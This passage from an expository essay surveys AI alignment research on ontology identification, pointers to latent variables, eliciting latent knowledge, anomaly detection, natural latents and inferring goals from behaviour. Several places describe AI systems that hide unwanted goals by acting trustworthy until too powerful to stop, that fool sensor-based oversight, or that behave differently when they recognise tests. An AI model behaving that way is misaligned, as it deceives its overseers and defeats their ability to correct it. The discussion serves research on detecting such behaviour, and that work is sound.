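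tsvibt uses a puzzle about buses to argue that such subgoals are especially common. Suppose buses arrive at random, six minutes apart on average. Only about 37 percent of them arrive after a gap of more than six minutes, but those buses pick up about 74 percent of the passengers, so a typical passenger finds herself on a crowded bus. In the same way, a subgoal that many agents share is more likely to be among the subgoals of any given agent. He adds that most of the hard work in achieving something often lies in preparation, as when a person solving a Rubik's cube against the clock studies it before making a move. Preparation consists largely of having ideas, and good ideas tend to be useful for many purposes. An agent with a very ambitious goal might therefore spend nearly all its time on things that a harmless agent would do too.

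Unfamiliar goals are also harder to recognise. An observer who had never heard of complex numbers or met a mathematician would struggle to interpret the behaviour of someone obsessed with proving the Riemann hypothesis. People best understand activities that serve their own ends, so they are likely to have the most trouble understanding behaviour that would show how a mind's goals differ from theirs.

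These problems can arise even if the mind hides nothing. If developers also penalise behaviour that seems to pursue an unwanted goal, they may remove the goal, or they may only teach the system to pursue it in ways that look acceptable. For example, the system could gather computing power as a trustworthy system would, then later use it for that goal. Developers could forbid every activity they did not understand, but the system would then be much less useful.

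tsvibt does not know how close to a typical goal an agent could get by pursuing only widely shared subgoals, though he suspects quite close. The concealment is also incomplete. Some subgoals interfere with certain final goals, so pursuing them is evidence against those goals. The farmer cannot, for instance, be trying above all to avoid feeding a hated regime that will seize whatever he grows. And an agent must usually do something distinctive in the end to get what it wants. The danger is that it might do so only once it was too powerful for anyone to stop.

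### What ants could ask of humans

tsvibt's argument is about whether people can know that a mind has a certain goal and will keep it. The computer scientist Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, assumes that an AI would do as people asked and considers whether they would have anything sensible to ask for. His chapter appears in *Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A superintelligent AI, he argues, would probably have options that no human had ever imagined and that human concepts fitted badly.

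Nobody can give an example of an option that humans could not imagine. Conitzer therefore supposes that ants have somehow aligned humans with the ants' interests, and he writes seven short memoirs in the voices of humans who serve them. These humans have to do what the ants want, as the ants' own concepts define it, rather than what people would consider good for ants.

At first the ants direct the humans to particular tasks. The humans build bridges for the ants' colonies and kill anteaters with spears, and they do both well. But they never study the world, so when an infectious disease starts killing large numbers of ants, the humans don't know what to do and carry on as before.

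In the second memoir the humans have more freedom, and a reward guides them. They feel deep satisfaction whenever they kill an anteater beside a colony, so they cover much of the land with anteater farms and release the anteaters near the ants to spear them. Sometimes an anteater eats many ants before being speared. This is Goodhart's law again, but the ants are worse off than the people in most such stories. People could at least see afterwards why an AI had made too many paperclips. The ants have no concept of a farm, so they could never find out what had gone wrong.

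The next three memoirs try to prevent such surprises by restricting the humans:

- The humans may study whatever they like, but they help the ants only in the old ways, as an AI trained on demonstrations might. They identify the fungus that is killing the colonies and do nothing about it. With fewer bridges to build, they have more time to study.
- The humans may only pass on information, like an AI that does nothing but answer questions. They can tell the ants where food and predators are, but they cannot explain infection to them.
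- The humans may act on theories that the ants don't understand, but only in ways that ants would recognise. They lead infected ants away from the colony, which helps for a while. An antifungal drug is off-limits, and many colonies collapse.

In the sixth memoir, the ants' way of life is sacred, but the humans may otherwise do as they think best. They fill Mars with laboratories, guard against new diseases, start intervening in volcanic eruptions and spread through the galaxy, all to keep the ants safe. The ants don't know what a planet is. They might have liked to live on other planets in slightly different ant hills, but the rule that protects their hills forbids it.

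In the last memoir, a spaceship engineer describes a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences, which is trying to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. Coherent extrapolated volition would do much the same for people. After some controversy, the council has decided that certain ants should travel at close to the speed of light so that they can watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, because ants that could understand such possibilities would have to be different from actual ants. If the council chose to maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be following its own view of what is good for ants.

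The humans can therefore cure the disease only if they may go beyond the ants' concepts, but then the ants have little say in what happens. The possible outcomes are not equally bad, though. Conitzer allows that some people might accept the arrangement in which humans protect the ants from every danger, though those ants miss opportunities they never knew about. The memoirs make a stronger case that ants could not ask for the best available outcome than that they could not ask for a good one.

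Solving either Conitzer's problem or tsvibt's would leave the other unsolved. A way to prove that an AI wanted X would not help people who could not think of a suitable X, and people could have a perfect description of what they would want without knowing whether the AI was pursuing it.

### Smaller gaps, language and tools

Conitzer suspects that many researchers who work on AI alignment have in mind something less extreme than an AI that is to people as people are to ants. He discusses several possibilities:

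- AI might not get much further than people. With a lifetime of study, or several generations of work, people might just about follow it on any one topic. He thinks it unlikely that human intelligence is already near a maximum, since humans appeared so recently. It seems more plausible to him that language and culture will let people keep learning, but a century of quantum physics has not given them a good intuitive grasp of it.
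- AI might be vastly superior only in some respects, such as speed, scale or engineering. He finds this more realistic.
- AI might imitate people extremely well with little real understanding, and still be dangerous.
- AI that was not superintelligent might be able to build one that was. It could perhaps help people prepare, but it would probably be as much in the dark as they were.
- AI might surpass people intellectually but have no access to what it is like to be human. People would then have something to tell it that it could not find out for itself.

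For the full gap, Conitzer thinks the prospects depend on some of the hardest questions in philosophy. If there are facts about right and wrong, a superintelligent AI might discover them, and people could feel more comfortable leaving matters to it. But they might not like the answer if the right thing were to let humanity die out and fill the universe with lizards. Conitzer suggests that aligning such an AI may be "philosophy-complete", meaning that doing it really well would require solving every problem in philosophy. He adapts the term from computer science, where researchers often find good approximate solutions to problems they cannot solve efficiently in general.

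People also have language, which ants lack. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, argues that people don't trade with ants because they cannot communicate with them, not because ants have nothing to offer. She estimates that a colony of a million ants could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 worth of food a day, while a human cleaner in the United States costs about $35 an hour. AI systems can communicate with people. Even if people lacked most of an AI's concepts, Grace thinks useful exchanges would need very few of them. An offer as simple as "go over there and we won't kill you" would help ants a lot.

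She is writing about trade, but her point also applies to instructions. Ants that could talk would not need the concept of a fungus to complain that too many of them were dying and ask humans to prevent it. The humans could then develop the drug. A literal-minded human might instead seal each ant in its own jar, but the ants could object to the jars. They could not object to a harm they were unable to notice or describe, so language reduces Conitzer's problem without removing it.

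People disagree about how far language and tools could extend human understanding. One participant in an online debate argued that fish cannot comprehend chimpanzees and chimpanzees cannot comprehend humans, so there is no reason to expect humans to comprehend whatever comes next. Another replied that more intelligent beings are also better at explaining things. People can convey simple goals to a chimpanzee or a dog, while a fish can convey nothing to an amoeba, so a superintelligent AI might be extremely good at explaining its goals if it wanted to. Writing lets people work through things they cannot remember all at once, but it would not help with an idea that took 100,000 pages to express if understanding each page required keeping most of the others in mind.

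A participant in the same debate proposed a test that avoids arguing about what counts as understanding. An AI explains its goals to a person and then gives her thousand-word descriptions of several possible futures, which she ranks as she thinks the AI would. Ten futures make 45 pairs, and she would order about half of them correctly by guessing. If she got 25 right before the explanation and 40 afterwards, she would have learned something about the AI's goals, whatever terms the AI used for them. A chimpanzee could not do a similar exercise with a human's goals.

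The sceptic in the debate doubted that an AI could describe such futures in human language. The test would leave out any future that people could not grasp from a description, and those futures are the ones that worry Conitzer. The test also depends on the AI's honesty, because a person might learn to predict the AI's stated ranking perfectly even if the AI never acts on it.

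## First dispute: does a pointer keep picking out what was meant?

Aiming at a property without understanding it requires a pointer to it, such as a description or a set of examples. What a pointer picks out can change without anyone intending it, as happened when "Madagascar" became the name of an island. Something similar might happen to an AI system's pointers as it learns things its developers never knew. Some researchers consider this the main conceptual obstacle to directing advanced AI. Others reply that a system clever enough to outgrow its instructions would also be clever enough to know what people meant by them.

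### A diamond maximiser learns nuclear physics

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* considers a goal that ought to be easy to define, which is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. In diamond, each carbon atom bonds to four others. Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not what is inside them. They build an AI whose world-model is a list of atoms, each with a number for its type (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms it bonds to. They can then write the goal in one line:

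U = the number of type-6 atoms bonded to exactly four other type-6 atoms

The AI later does experiments that reveal protons, neutrons and electrons. A chemist who learned about these would conclude that a carbon atom is one with six protons in its nucleus, and would carry on making diamonds. But nothing in the formula tells the AI to do the same. A nuclear world-model contains no type-6 objects, so U is zero there whatever the AI does. If the AI gives the nuclear model a probability of 0.999 and some strange model with indivisible atoms 0.001, the expected utility of an action a is

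EU(a) = 0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × U(a in the world of indivisible atoms)

Only the world of indivisible atoms affects the AI's choices, although the AI is almost sure that this world doesn't exist. In Arbital's version, the AI cannot consider any other kind of world, so its best explanation of the experiments is a giant computer, built from indivisible atoms, that simulates nuclear physics and controls what the AI's webcam shows. The AI would then try to make diamonds in the imaginary world outside that computer.

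Ontology identification is the problem of finding the intended thing in a world-model whose basic parts the designers did not foresee. The problem can arise even if the AI discovers no new physics. A practical AI would probably represent an aeroplane's wings as wings when designing them and as atoms only when doing chemistry. It might also find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it revised its physics.

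Updating the definition can also raise questions the old one never settled. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, so somebody has to decide whether a diamond-like crystal made from it counts as diamond. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. People could know every relevant fact about a chimpanzee's brain and still have to decide how much to care about the chimpanzee.

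The AI could ask its programmers, but then it needs a pointer to them. If its definition of a programmer mentions carbon atoms, the same problem returns. A commenter on the article objected that no sensible design would define programmers this way. The AI would learn the word from experience, and when its theory of physics changed, its beliefs about what the word refers to would change too, as people's beliefs do. The commenter thought the difficulty arose because the example was so simple that people are tempted to write the definition by hand.

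This is a good objection to the diamond maximiser, which fails because its definition of diamond is fixed. The objection doesn't settle which concept an AI would learn from experience, since the same examples may fit several.

### Pointing at a strawberry

In Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, one person puts objects on a pedestal in front of an AI's webcam, and another presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry there. The developers hope the AI will learn to put strawberries on the pedestal. Arbital's *Goal-concept identification* addresses only how to make the AI bring a real strawberry and not a plastic one. It sets aside harder questions, such as how to prevent the AI from mugging someone for a strawberry.

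Each button press comes at the end of a causal chain. A strawberry is on the pedestal, the woman sees it, judges that it is a strawberry, and presses the button. The examples fit all these events equally well if she never makes a mistake, but they fit the later events better if she does. Suppose she labels 1,000 objects. Twice, a plastic strawberry fools her, and once she slips and presses the button by accident while a scarf is on the pedestal. "There is a strawberry" then matches 997 of her labels, "she thinks there is a strawberry" matches 999, and "something presses the button" matches all 1,000.

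A learner that favours simple concepts might still settle on strawberries and treat the three exceptions as noise. Arbital warns that this could change as the AI becomes more capable. An AI that knows little psychology cannot reliably predict the woman's mistakes. Once it understands people well, it can predict those mistakes easily, and the concept that best fits her labels is no longer the one the developers wanted.

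The AI cannot resolve the ambiguity by experiment, because if it makes a convincing plastic strawberry to see whether this counts, the woman presses the button. Asking her which of the two she means would work better, provided the AI does not influence her answer. Developers could also tell it to stay close to the examples, perhaps by buying the same brand of strawberry from the same supermarket. This is fairly safe, but it limits the AI to familiar methods, like the humans in Conitzer's story who could help the ants only in the old ways.

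### Wentworth's pointers problem

John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem*, the essay that Demski followed up, argues that the difficulty arises because human values are mostly about latent variables, which are quantities in a world-model that are inferred and never directly observed. People sense only light, sound and the like, and from these they infer that there are trees, cars and other people. Someone may want a friend who disappeared ten years ago to have had a happy life, even if she will never find out. She wants this to be true, and merely believing it would not satisfy her.

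An AI that learned only from people's judgements could miss the difference. In Wentworth's example, the AI shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank those worlds. They rank a world low when they see news pictures of mass graves, but they don't notice killings that the pictures leave out. The AI may conclude that people prefer mass killings to go unreported. To avoid this, it has to aim at the true values of the latent variables, not people's estimates of them.

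But a latent variable may have no true value. If someone wants ghosts to be happy and there are no ghosts, nothing in the world could satisfy the wish. Wentworth argues that this makes it hard for an AI to choose which world-model to use, because the person's own model may give wrong predictions and a better one may not contain the variables that matter to her.

A reviewer of the essay described a way for a goal to survive a change of model. One defines a reward r on the states of a deliberately loose ontology, S₀. The agent then considers only those detailed models that come with an interpretation map, ι, which assigns each detailed state s to a state in S₀. The reward for s is

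r(ι(s))

In the diamond example, the map would assign every atom with six protons to "carbon atom", and the agent could keep counting as before. A goal about latent variables therefore doesn't require knowing the right physics in advance, as long as S₀ is loose enough to fit the true model. The reviewer acknowledged that different hypotheses might make the same predictions. An interpretation that excluded carbon-14 might fit the evidence as well as one that included it, and the agent couldn't tell which one its programmers wanted.

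### Whether shared language supplies the match

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected that an advanced AI would understand what people mean. People could find the variables in its world-model that match a human concept just by expressing the concept in English. He asked Wentworth to imagine an alien who, after a long conversation, shares the human concept of happiness but doesn't care whether humans are happy. Ngo thought the problem with this alien was its motivation, and that this was quite different from the problem with ghosts.

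Wentworth answered that a match can exist without anyone having found it. Developers train a system with a feedback signal, which has to depend on the right variable. Suppose they train an AI to maximise how often Wentworth pushes a button, and he promises to push it if the AI designs a fusion power generator. Even if the AI knows exactly what he wants, it will be willing to give him a design with side effects that he won't notice until he has pushed the button.

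Language models have since given Ngo's premise much support. One participant in the discussion observed that a person can ask a robot for butter and get it, even though neither can define butter mathematically. But Wentworth's example shows that an AI can understand a request perfectly while its training points it at something else. Ngo would call this a problem of motivation, but that does not make it easier to solve.

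Another participant noticed that "the AI understands what I mean" could describe two abilities. The AI might have a concept that applies to the same things as the speaker's, or it might be very good at predicting what the speaker will say and do. In ordinary conversation, the two are hard to tell apart.

### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a situation where this difference matters. In its thought experiment, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Part of the AI, the predictor, takes a plan for operating the machinery and predicts what a camera will show. People choose plans whose predicted videos look good, because the plans are too complicated for them to understand.

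A plan might look good because it leads to someone replacing the diamond with a fake. The predictor must in some sense represent the replacement, or it could not have predicted the video correctly. The developers therefore train a reporter, an extra part of the network that uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

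Two very different reporters would do perfectly in this training. A direct translator translates what the predictor represents about the diamond into human terms, while a human simulator reports what a person would believe after watching the video.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
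| A thief obviously steals it | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | A diamond | No | Yes |

The training data cannot include the last case with the right label, because people would get it wrong. The other examples, like the farmer's fence, do not distinguish the two. If people mislabel a few, the examples favour the simulator, as the plastic strawberries did. The thought experiment thus assumes, as Ngo claims, that the AI represents the fact people care about, and raises the question of how training could single out that fact.

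Christiano and colleagues tested possible solutions in a kind of game. One player proposes a training method, and the other tries to describe a conceivable situation in which it would produce the wrong reporter. They discuss several proposals:

- Someone could operate the vault herself, try to fool other people and label the results. She knows about tricks that an observer would miss. But a reporter that simulated the best possible human observer would catch those tricks too, and still miss any that relied on physics nobody knows.
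- AI assistants could teach people the missing physics. However, training a network to exploit a pattern may take much less computation than explaining the pattern to a human being. If people instead adopted the network's whole world-model, it might contain nothing they recognised as a diamond.
- Developers could penalise complicated reporters, since a simulator has to contain an entire human world-model. But that model has a fixed size, whereas translation may become more complicated as the predictor's concepts move further from human ones. Eventually the simulator would be simpler.
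- Developers could favour reporters that answer before the predictor has finished working out the video. This fails if a thief rigs the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. It is then clear that people will believe the diamond is safe before it is clear whether he will steal it.

These counterexamples show only that each method could fail. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible that a reporter trained on easy questions would also answer hard ones honestly. They wanted a method that would work however capable AI became, so they rejected any that failed in even one conceivable case. They also considered only plain factual questions, so a solution would not settle whether to count carbon-14.

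### Flagging unusual reasons

The Alignment Research Center's next proposal, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), avoids translation. Researchers first collect cases in which the camera shows a diamond because the diamond is really there. They then look for an explanation of how the predictor's computations produce that image. When the predictor forecasts the same image in a new case, they check whether the same explanation applies. If a thief has left a fake, the image is the same but the explanation no longer applies, because the light doesn't come from an arrangement of atoms that has stayed in place.

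In mathematical terms, let f(x) be a number the network computes for an input x, such as how strongly it predicts a diamond on camera. The average over the trusted cases is E[f]. For a new input x*, the method asks how much of the difference

f(x*) − E[f]

comes from the mechanisms that make f vary in the trusted cases. An input can look ordinary and still be anomalous in this sense, if the network processes it in an unusual way.

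Nobody has to understand the explanation, which could be far too long to read, as long as a computer can find and test it. In this respect the proposal resembles Putnam's account of what "water" meant in 1750. The trusted cases serve as the samples, and "the diamond is safe" means that whatever normally produces the image is producing it now. People do need to know that the trusted cases were normal, and they would have to deal with false alarms, since a harmless change in the vault might alter how the image is produced.

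In 2022, ARC did not yet have an adequate definition of an explanation. Other researchers have tested simpler detectors that don't need one. EleutherAI trained "quirky" language models, which it describes in its *mad research update*. The models answered as accurately as they could when a prompt began with "Alice:" but used an unreliable rule when it began with "Bob:". A detector that has seen only Alice's answers should flag Bob's. Johnston et al. (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried a large variety of detectors. Some worked very well on some tasks, but none worked for every model and task. Johnston et al. concluded that the technique might suit low-stakes uses but probably needed further advances before high-stakes use.

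Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes a plan to explain how networks behave in training, use the explanations to predict how they will behave elsewhere, and then train them to avoid the bad behaviour. According to Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, ARC currently aims to predict a network's outputs from its mechanism at least as accurately as one could by running it on samples.

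The plan assumes that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely, and that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the regularity, to which he gives less than even odds. He estimates that ARC has about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. He still believes that explanations would help developers define a goal by the usual causes of what they observe. ARC has spent little time on that idea recently because he expects the main difficulty to be finding explanations at all.

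### Extrapolating a concept safely

An argument in *Implications of automated ontology identification* suggests that nobody could guarantee success at ARC's original task. If a method always found a reporter that never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", and that answers "yes" in at least one case beyond those people can label, one could add the new cases to the training data and run the method again. If the process never got stuck, it would stop only when it had answered every question correctly, even though it began with a limited set of labels for simple factual questions.

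This seems too good to be true, because people adjust their concepts in unfamiliar situations according to what they want. In the essay's example, the organisers of a paragliding event distinguished between licensed and unlicensed pilots. Then a very experienced pilot arrived from another country without a local licence. The organisers easily decided how to treat the newcomer, but their decision depended on the purpose of the distinction, which nobody could have learned from a list of licensed and unlicensed pilots.

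In an example from the discussion below the essay, a surgical robot turns a dog into its exact mirror image. The dog seems healthy but starves, because its mirror-image molecules are incompatible with all the food on Earth. A mirror-image diamond, however, would be just as good as the original. A reporter would have to know what people want from diamonds and dogs to know that it could extend "the diamond is safe" to the mirror image, but not "the dog is healthy".

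One commenter objected that the process could run forever without producing anything interesting. For example, a program that classifies Hungarian essays could learn in each round to handle essays with one more blank space at the end. Another suggested that a reporter could answer "ambiguous" in difficult cases, and a planner could then choose only plans that got a clear "yes". The essay already addresses this suggestion, arguing that knowing where to stop also requires knowledge of human values. Somebody who had never heard of mirror-image molecules, for instance, would see nothing ambiguous about the dog.

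The essay states that it contains no formal proof of impossibility. Its argument is persuasive against a guarantee that covers every case, but much less so against a method that usually works. People learn one another's concepts from a handful of examples, even though those examples always fit countless other concepts. One explanation is that the world makes some concepts much easier to learn than others.

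### Natural latents

The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that even very different minds will share many concepts, as one might expect if Lewis was right about natural properties. Wentworth argues that even an alien would notice trees, because it could learn something about other trees by examining one. He and David Lorell have tried to state the conditions under which two minds' concepts must match.

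*Natural Latents* introduces the idea with two pictures. Alice draws random green and purple lines. She copies her picture, erases the purple lines from the copy and sends it to Bob, who adds random purple lines of his own. Carol knows how both pictures were made and wants to predict Bob's from Alice's. She needs to remember only the green lines.

Let A and B be the two pictures and Λ (the Greek letter lambda) the green lines. Λ is a natural latent because it meets two conditions. The mediation condition is that once one knows Λ, neither picture gives any further information about the other:

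P(A, B | Λ) = P(A | Λ) × P(B | Λ)

The redundancy condition is that one can work out Λ from either picture alone, by functions f and g:

Λ = f(A) = g(B)

Suppose an AI and a person make the same predictions about the pictures A and B but use different latent variables. If the AI's variable, Λ, satisfies mediation and the person's, Λ′, satisfies redundancy, then Λ′ must be a function of Λ. Mediation makes A and B independent given Λ, so anything calculated from A is then independent of anything calculated from B. Since Λ′ can be calculated from either picture, it is independent of itself given Λ. Only a constant is independent of itself, so Λ′ is fixed once Λ is known. If both variables are natural latents, each determines the other, and a perfect translation exists.

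Real concepts satisfy the conditions only approximately. For example, a coin might be biased to land heads either 20 or 80 percent of the time. The bias is the only thing that connects one toss with another, so it satisfies mediation. A single toss does not reveal the bias, but a hundred tosses will give about 20 heads or about 80, so the bias is very nearly a natural latent for two batches of a hundred.

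This result answers part of Wentworth's worry about variables that exist in only one model. It does not cover every concept, since chairs may have little in common except that one person can sit on them, and "a good life" might not meet the conditions. The result also assumes that the AI and the person make the same predictions, but a superhuman AI would predict many things better than people do. It also might not rule out the human simulator. One can learn what people believe about the diamond from many different people's remarks, so those beliefs may be a natural latent too.

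The theory is still at an early stage. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) says the theory's proponents have worked through too few examples and have been vague about how the mathematics applies to them. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that the equivalent of one to ten full-time people work on the subject.

### Do different networks learn the same concepts?

Experiments can test whether networks converge. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the "Platonic representation hypothesis", which holds that networks trained on different data are coming to represent the world in the same way. They compared models of images with models of text by checking whether the same items were close together in both. The more capable language models matched the image models more closely. The highest scores were only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and the researchers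 left open whether the gap reflected noise or a real difference.

In a more striking result from 2025, Rishi Jha and colleagues trained a translator between models that turn texts into lists of numbers. It learned to convert one model's numbers into another's without ever being shown the same text in both forms. For some pairs of models, the translations had a similarity of up to 0.92 to the correct answers, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. The structures were rich enough, and the permitted translations restricted enough, for the translator to find the right match despite Newman's arbitrary matchings.

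In a 2026 study, Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić found that larger networks score higher on common measures of similarity even when there is no real agreement. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but the networks still tended to agree about which items were close neighbours.

These results make it more likely that developers could find ordinary concepts such as "strawberry" in an unfamiliar network. But the networks all learned from text and pictures that people had made or selected, which might be why their concepts are similar. The results provide little evidence about a system whose concepts come from scientific discoveries that no human has made.

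### What would settle the dispute

A direct test would train a reporter only on cases that people can judge, then question it about cases that would fool people but where the experimenters know the truth. The quirky models allow a simple version of this test. In EleutherAI's original 2023 experiments, a probe (a simple formula applied to a model's activations) often recovered the right answer when the model gave Bob's. On questions harder than those in its training, the probe closed about 75 percent of the gap between the model's truthful and untruthful answers. This is encouraging, but the researchers had trained the error into the model, and both Alice's and Bob's answers used human concepts.

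The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has suggested a small simulated world that comes closer to the guarded diamond. A robot can push rocks and a diamond around a grid, two cameras record colours, and a plate measures weight. After 200 steps, a thief wakes up and tries to push the diamond off the grid. A detector would have to distinguish plans that keep the diamond in place from plans that put objects of the right colour in front of the cameras and an object of the right weight on the plate. ARC expects this to be easy for an ordinary trained reporter, because simulating a human would be no simpler than reporting the truth. Harder versions would use a predictor that had learned regularities unknown to the people who labelled its training data. They would also let a planner search for plans that the reporter approves, to test whether its answers stay accurate under the pressure that Goodhart's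 law describes.

If reporters kept passing such tests as the gap in knowledge grew, that would be good evidence that pointers to concrete things keep picking out what was meant. Repeated failures would support those who think people must first understand the network's concepts. Neither result would settle cases like the foreign pilot's, where the old concept doesn't determine an answer and people haven't yet decided what they want the concept to mean.

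## Second dispute: does behaviour reveal the goal?

Developers who have specified the right goal still have to find out whether their system has it. The obvious way is to watch what it does. People learn one another's goals this way all the time, and Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting a system's behaviour from what would be rational for it to do, suggests that the same should work for machines. Sceptics reply that any behaviour fits many goals, and that more observation may not narrow them down.

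### Different rewards, same behaviour

Suppose an agent earns a reward R each time it moves from one state, s, to another, s′, and chooses its moves to maximise the total. Each step into the future multiplies a reward's value by a factor γ (the Greek letter gamma), which is at most 1. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that one can give every state any number Φ(s) and replace R with

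R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

without changing which policy is best.

For example, a woman can walk to work through a park or along a noisy road. Arriving is worth 10 to her, the noise is worth −2, and she values later rewards as much as immediate ones, so γ = 1. The park route is worth 10 and the road 8. Let Φ be 5 in the park and 0 everywhere else. She then gains 5 when she enters the park and loses 5 when she leaves, so neither route's total changes. An observer who sees her walk through the park every day cannot tell whether she is indifferent to being there or enjoys going in and equally dislikes coming out.

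This ambiguity is fairly harmless, because an observer who picks the wrong one of these rewards will still predict her route correctly, even if the city moves the paths. Other ambiguities disappear when circumstances change. If the park is both quieter and quicker, her route doesn't reveal which she cares about, but a detour inside the park might. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed in 2016 that an observer could resolve this second kind of ambiguity by watching an agent in enough different environments, provided that the agent always acts optimally.

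### Rational, anti-rational or neither

People do not always act optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer about an agent's preferences without assuming that it acts optimally. They divide an agent into a reward function, R, and a planner, p, which turns a reward function into a policy, π. The planner contains all the agent's skill and biases. The observer sees only the policy and looks for a planner and reward function that would produce it, so that p(R) = π.

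Suppose a man always takes cake at lunch and salad at dinner. Let R be a reward function that gives 1 to each of these choices and 0 to the alternatives. His behaviour fits all of the following:

- He is rational and his reward function is R. He picks whatever has the highest reward.
- He is anti-rational and his reward function is −R. Cake at lunch is worth −1 to him and salad 0, and he picks whatever has the lowest reward, so he takes the cake.
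- He has no goal. Every option is worth 0 to him, and he takes cake at lunch and salad at dinner by reflex.

His friends would probably say instead that he wants to eat healthily but gives in to temptation at lunch. His behaviour fits the exact opposite explanation equally well, in which he wants to ruin his health but his planner reverses his preferences before acting on them.

Watching him for longer would not help, since Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation. Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, would not help either. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Running the planner on the reward function produces the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The three explanations in the list each consist of the policy and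 a few extra lines of code, so they are about as simple as any explanation can be. The friends' explanation and its opposite differ by only two minus signs, so an observer who prefers simplicity still cannot tell a person's goals from the reverse of those goals.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the friends' explanation, if fully detailed, would be considerably longer than the three simple ones. It would have to state how strong each of the man's biases is and when it operates. In experiments, for example, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture, because nobody has a formal definition of a reasonable explanation. The results also assume a reasonable programming language, because someone who had decided in advance to favour the friends' explanation could invent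 a language in which it was a single character.

Someone who only wants to predict the man's meals can ignore the problem, since all the explanations lead to the same predictions. But someone who wants to help him needs to know which explanation is right. So does anyone checking an AI system whose planning may improve, because an anti-rational agent with the reward −R would reverse its behaviour if it became rational.

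### Assuming that the agent makes sense

The American philosopher Donald Davidson described a similar problem in the 1970s. He imagined an interpreter who meets speakers of an unknown language. Whether a speaker accepts a sentence depends on both what it means and what he believes, and the interpreter knows neither. If he accepts a sentence whenever it rains, the sentence might mean "it is raining", or it might mean "the sky is clear" and he is always wrong about the weather. Davidson's solution was a principle of charity, which says that the interpreter should assume the speaker's beliefs are mostly true and consistent by her own standards, and choose the translation that makes them so.

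David Lewis extended the problem to desires. In his 1974 paper "Radical Interpretation", he asked how someone who knew every physical fact about a man named Karl could work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Lewis required that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does, and that they make sense for a person with his life history. In the cake example, the first requirement excludes the reflex and the anti-rational planner, and the second counts against the man wanting to ruin his own health.

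Armstrong and Mindermann likewise conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation, since people often agree about one another's goals and mistakes. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a machine could infer the rest from a few simple ones.

It is less clear that charity helps with checking an AI system. It is reasonable to assume that a system is competent if it keeps succeeding at difficult tasks. But an observer who assumes that it wants what it ought to want has assumed what she was trying to check. Lewis's appeal to life history doesn't solve this, because the nearest thing an AI system has to a life history is its training, and the comparison with evolution suggests that training may produce goals other than the one it rewards.

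### Known goals in new situations

An observer who knows an agent's goal, and knows that the agent is rational, may still be unable to predict its behaviour because she does not know what it believes. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out how much she can still predict. They assume that an AI has a world-model and takes whichever action the model predicts will be best, and that the observer can measure the outcome the AI is trying to maximise. They also assume that the AI is "grounded", meaning that its model correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the environment where the observer has watched it.

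In their main example, an AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. One can think of the patients as five equally common types, two of which have healthy blood pressure. Treatment B cures both of these, and A cures only one. Each treatment also cures one of the three types with poor blood pressure. B therefore cures three fifths of patients and A cures two fifths, so the AI prefers B.

Suppose doctors now use the AI for patients who also take a drug that corrects their blood pressure. Nothing changes for the two types whose blood pressure was already healthy, so B keeps its lead of one type in five, or 0.2. But there are no data on how the other three types respond to either treatment once their blood pressure is healthy. The AI's world-model might predict that only B will cure them, or that only A will. The advantage that the AI expects B to have could therefore be anything from

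0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4  to  0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8

and the observer cannot tell which treatment it will choose.

She could predict the AI's choice if the new situation were more like the old one. If nine tenths of patients had always had healthy blood pressure, and B's lead among them still added 0.2 to its overall expected advantage, the unknown tenth could change that total by at most 0.1. B's expected advantage would then be at least 0.1, so she could be sure that the AI would choose B. Watching the AI in several environments also narrows the range. But Bellot and colleagues prove that she cannot rule out any decision if she knows only that something about the patients' blood pressure has changed, not how.

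They also considered an AI whose real goal is something that usually accompanies recovery. If this substitute is present in at least 90 percent of recoveries, the observer can conclude only that B's advantage, by the AI's own standards, is between −0.64 and 0.82. If she knows nothing about how the substitute is related to recovery, the range is −1 to 1, and she can't infer anything from her observations about what the AI will do in the new setting. The bounds are therefore useful mainly to someone who already knows roughly what the AI's goal is.

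### Models that recognise tests

Developers usually test a system before release and hope that it will behave in the same way afterwards. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, argues that this inference can fail if the system can recognise tests. The central theorem makes three assumptions:

1. Testers observe behaviour in only a limited set of situations.
2. A system's behaviour may depend on cues that it is in a test.
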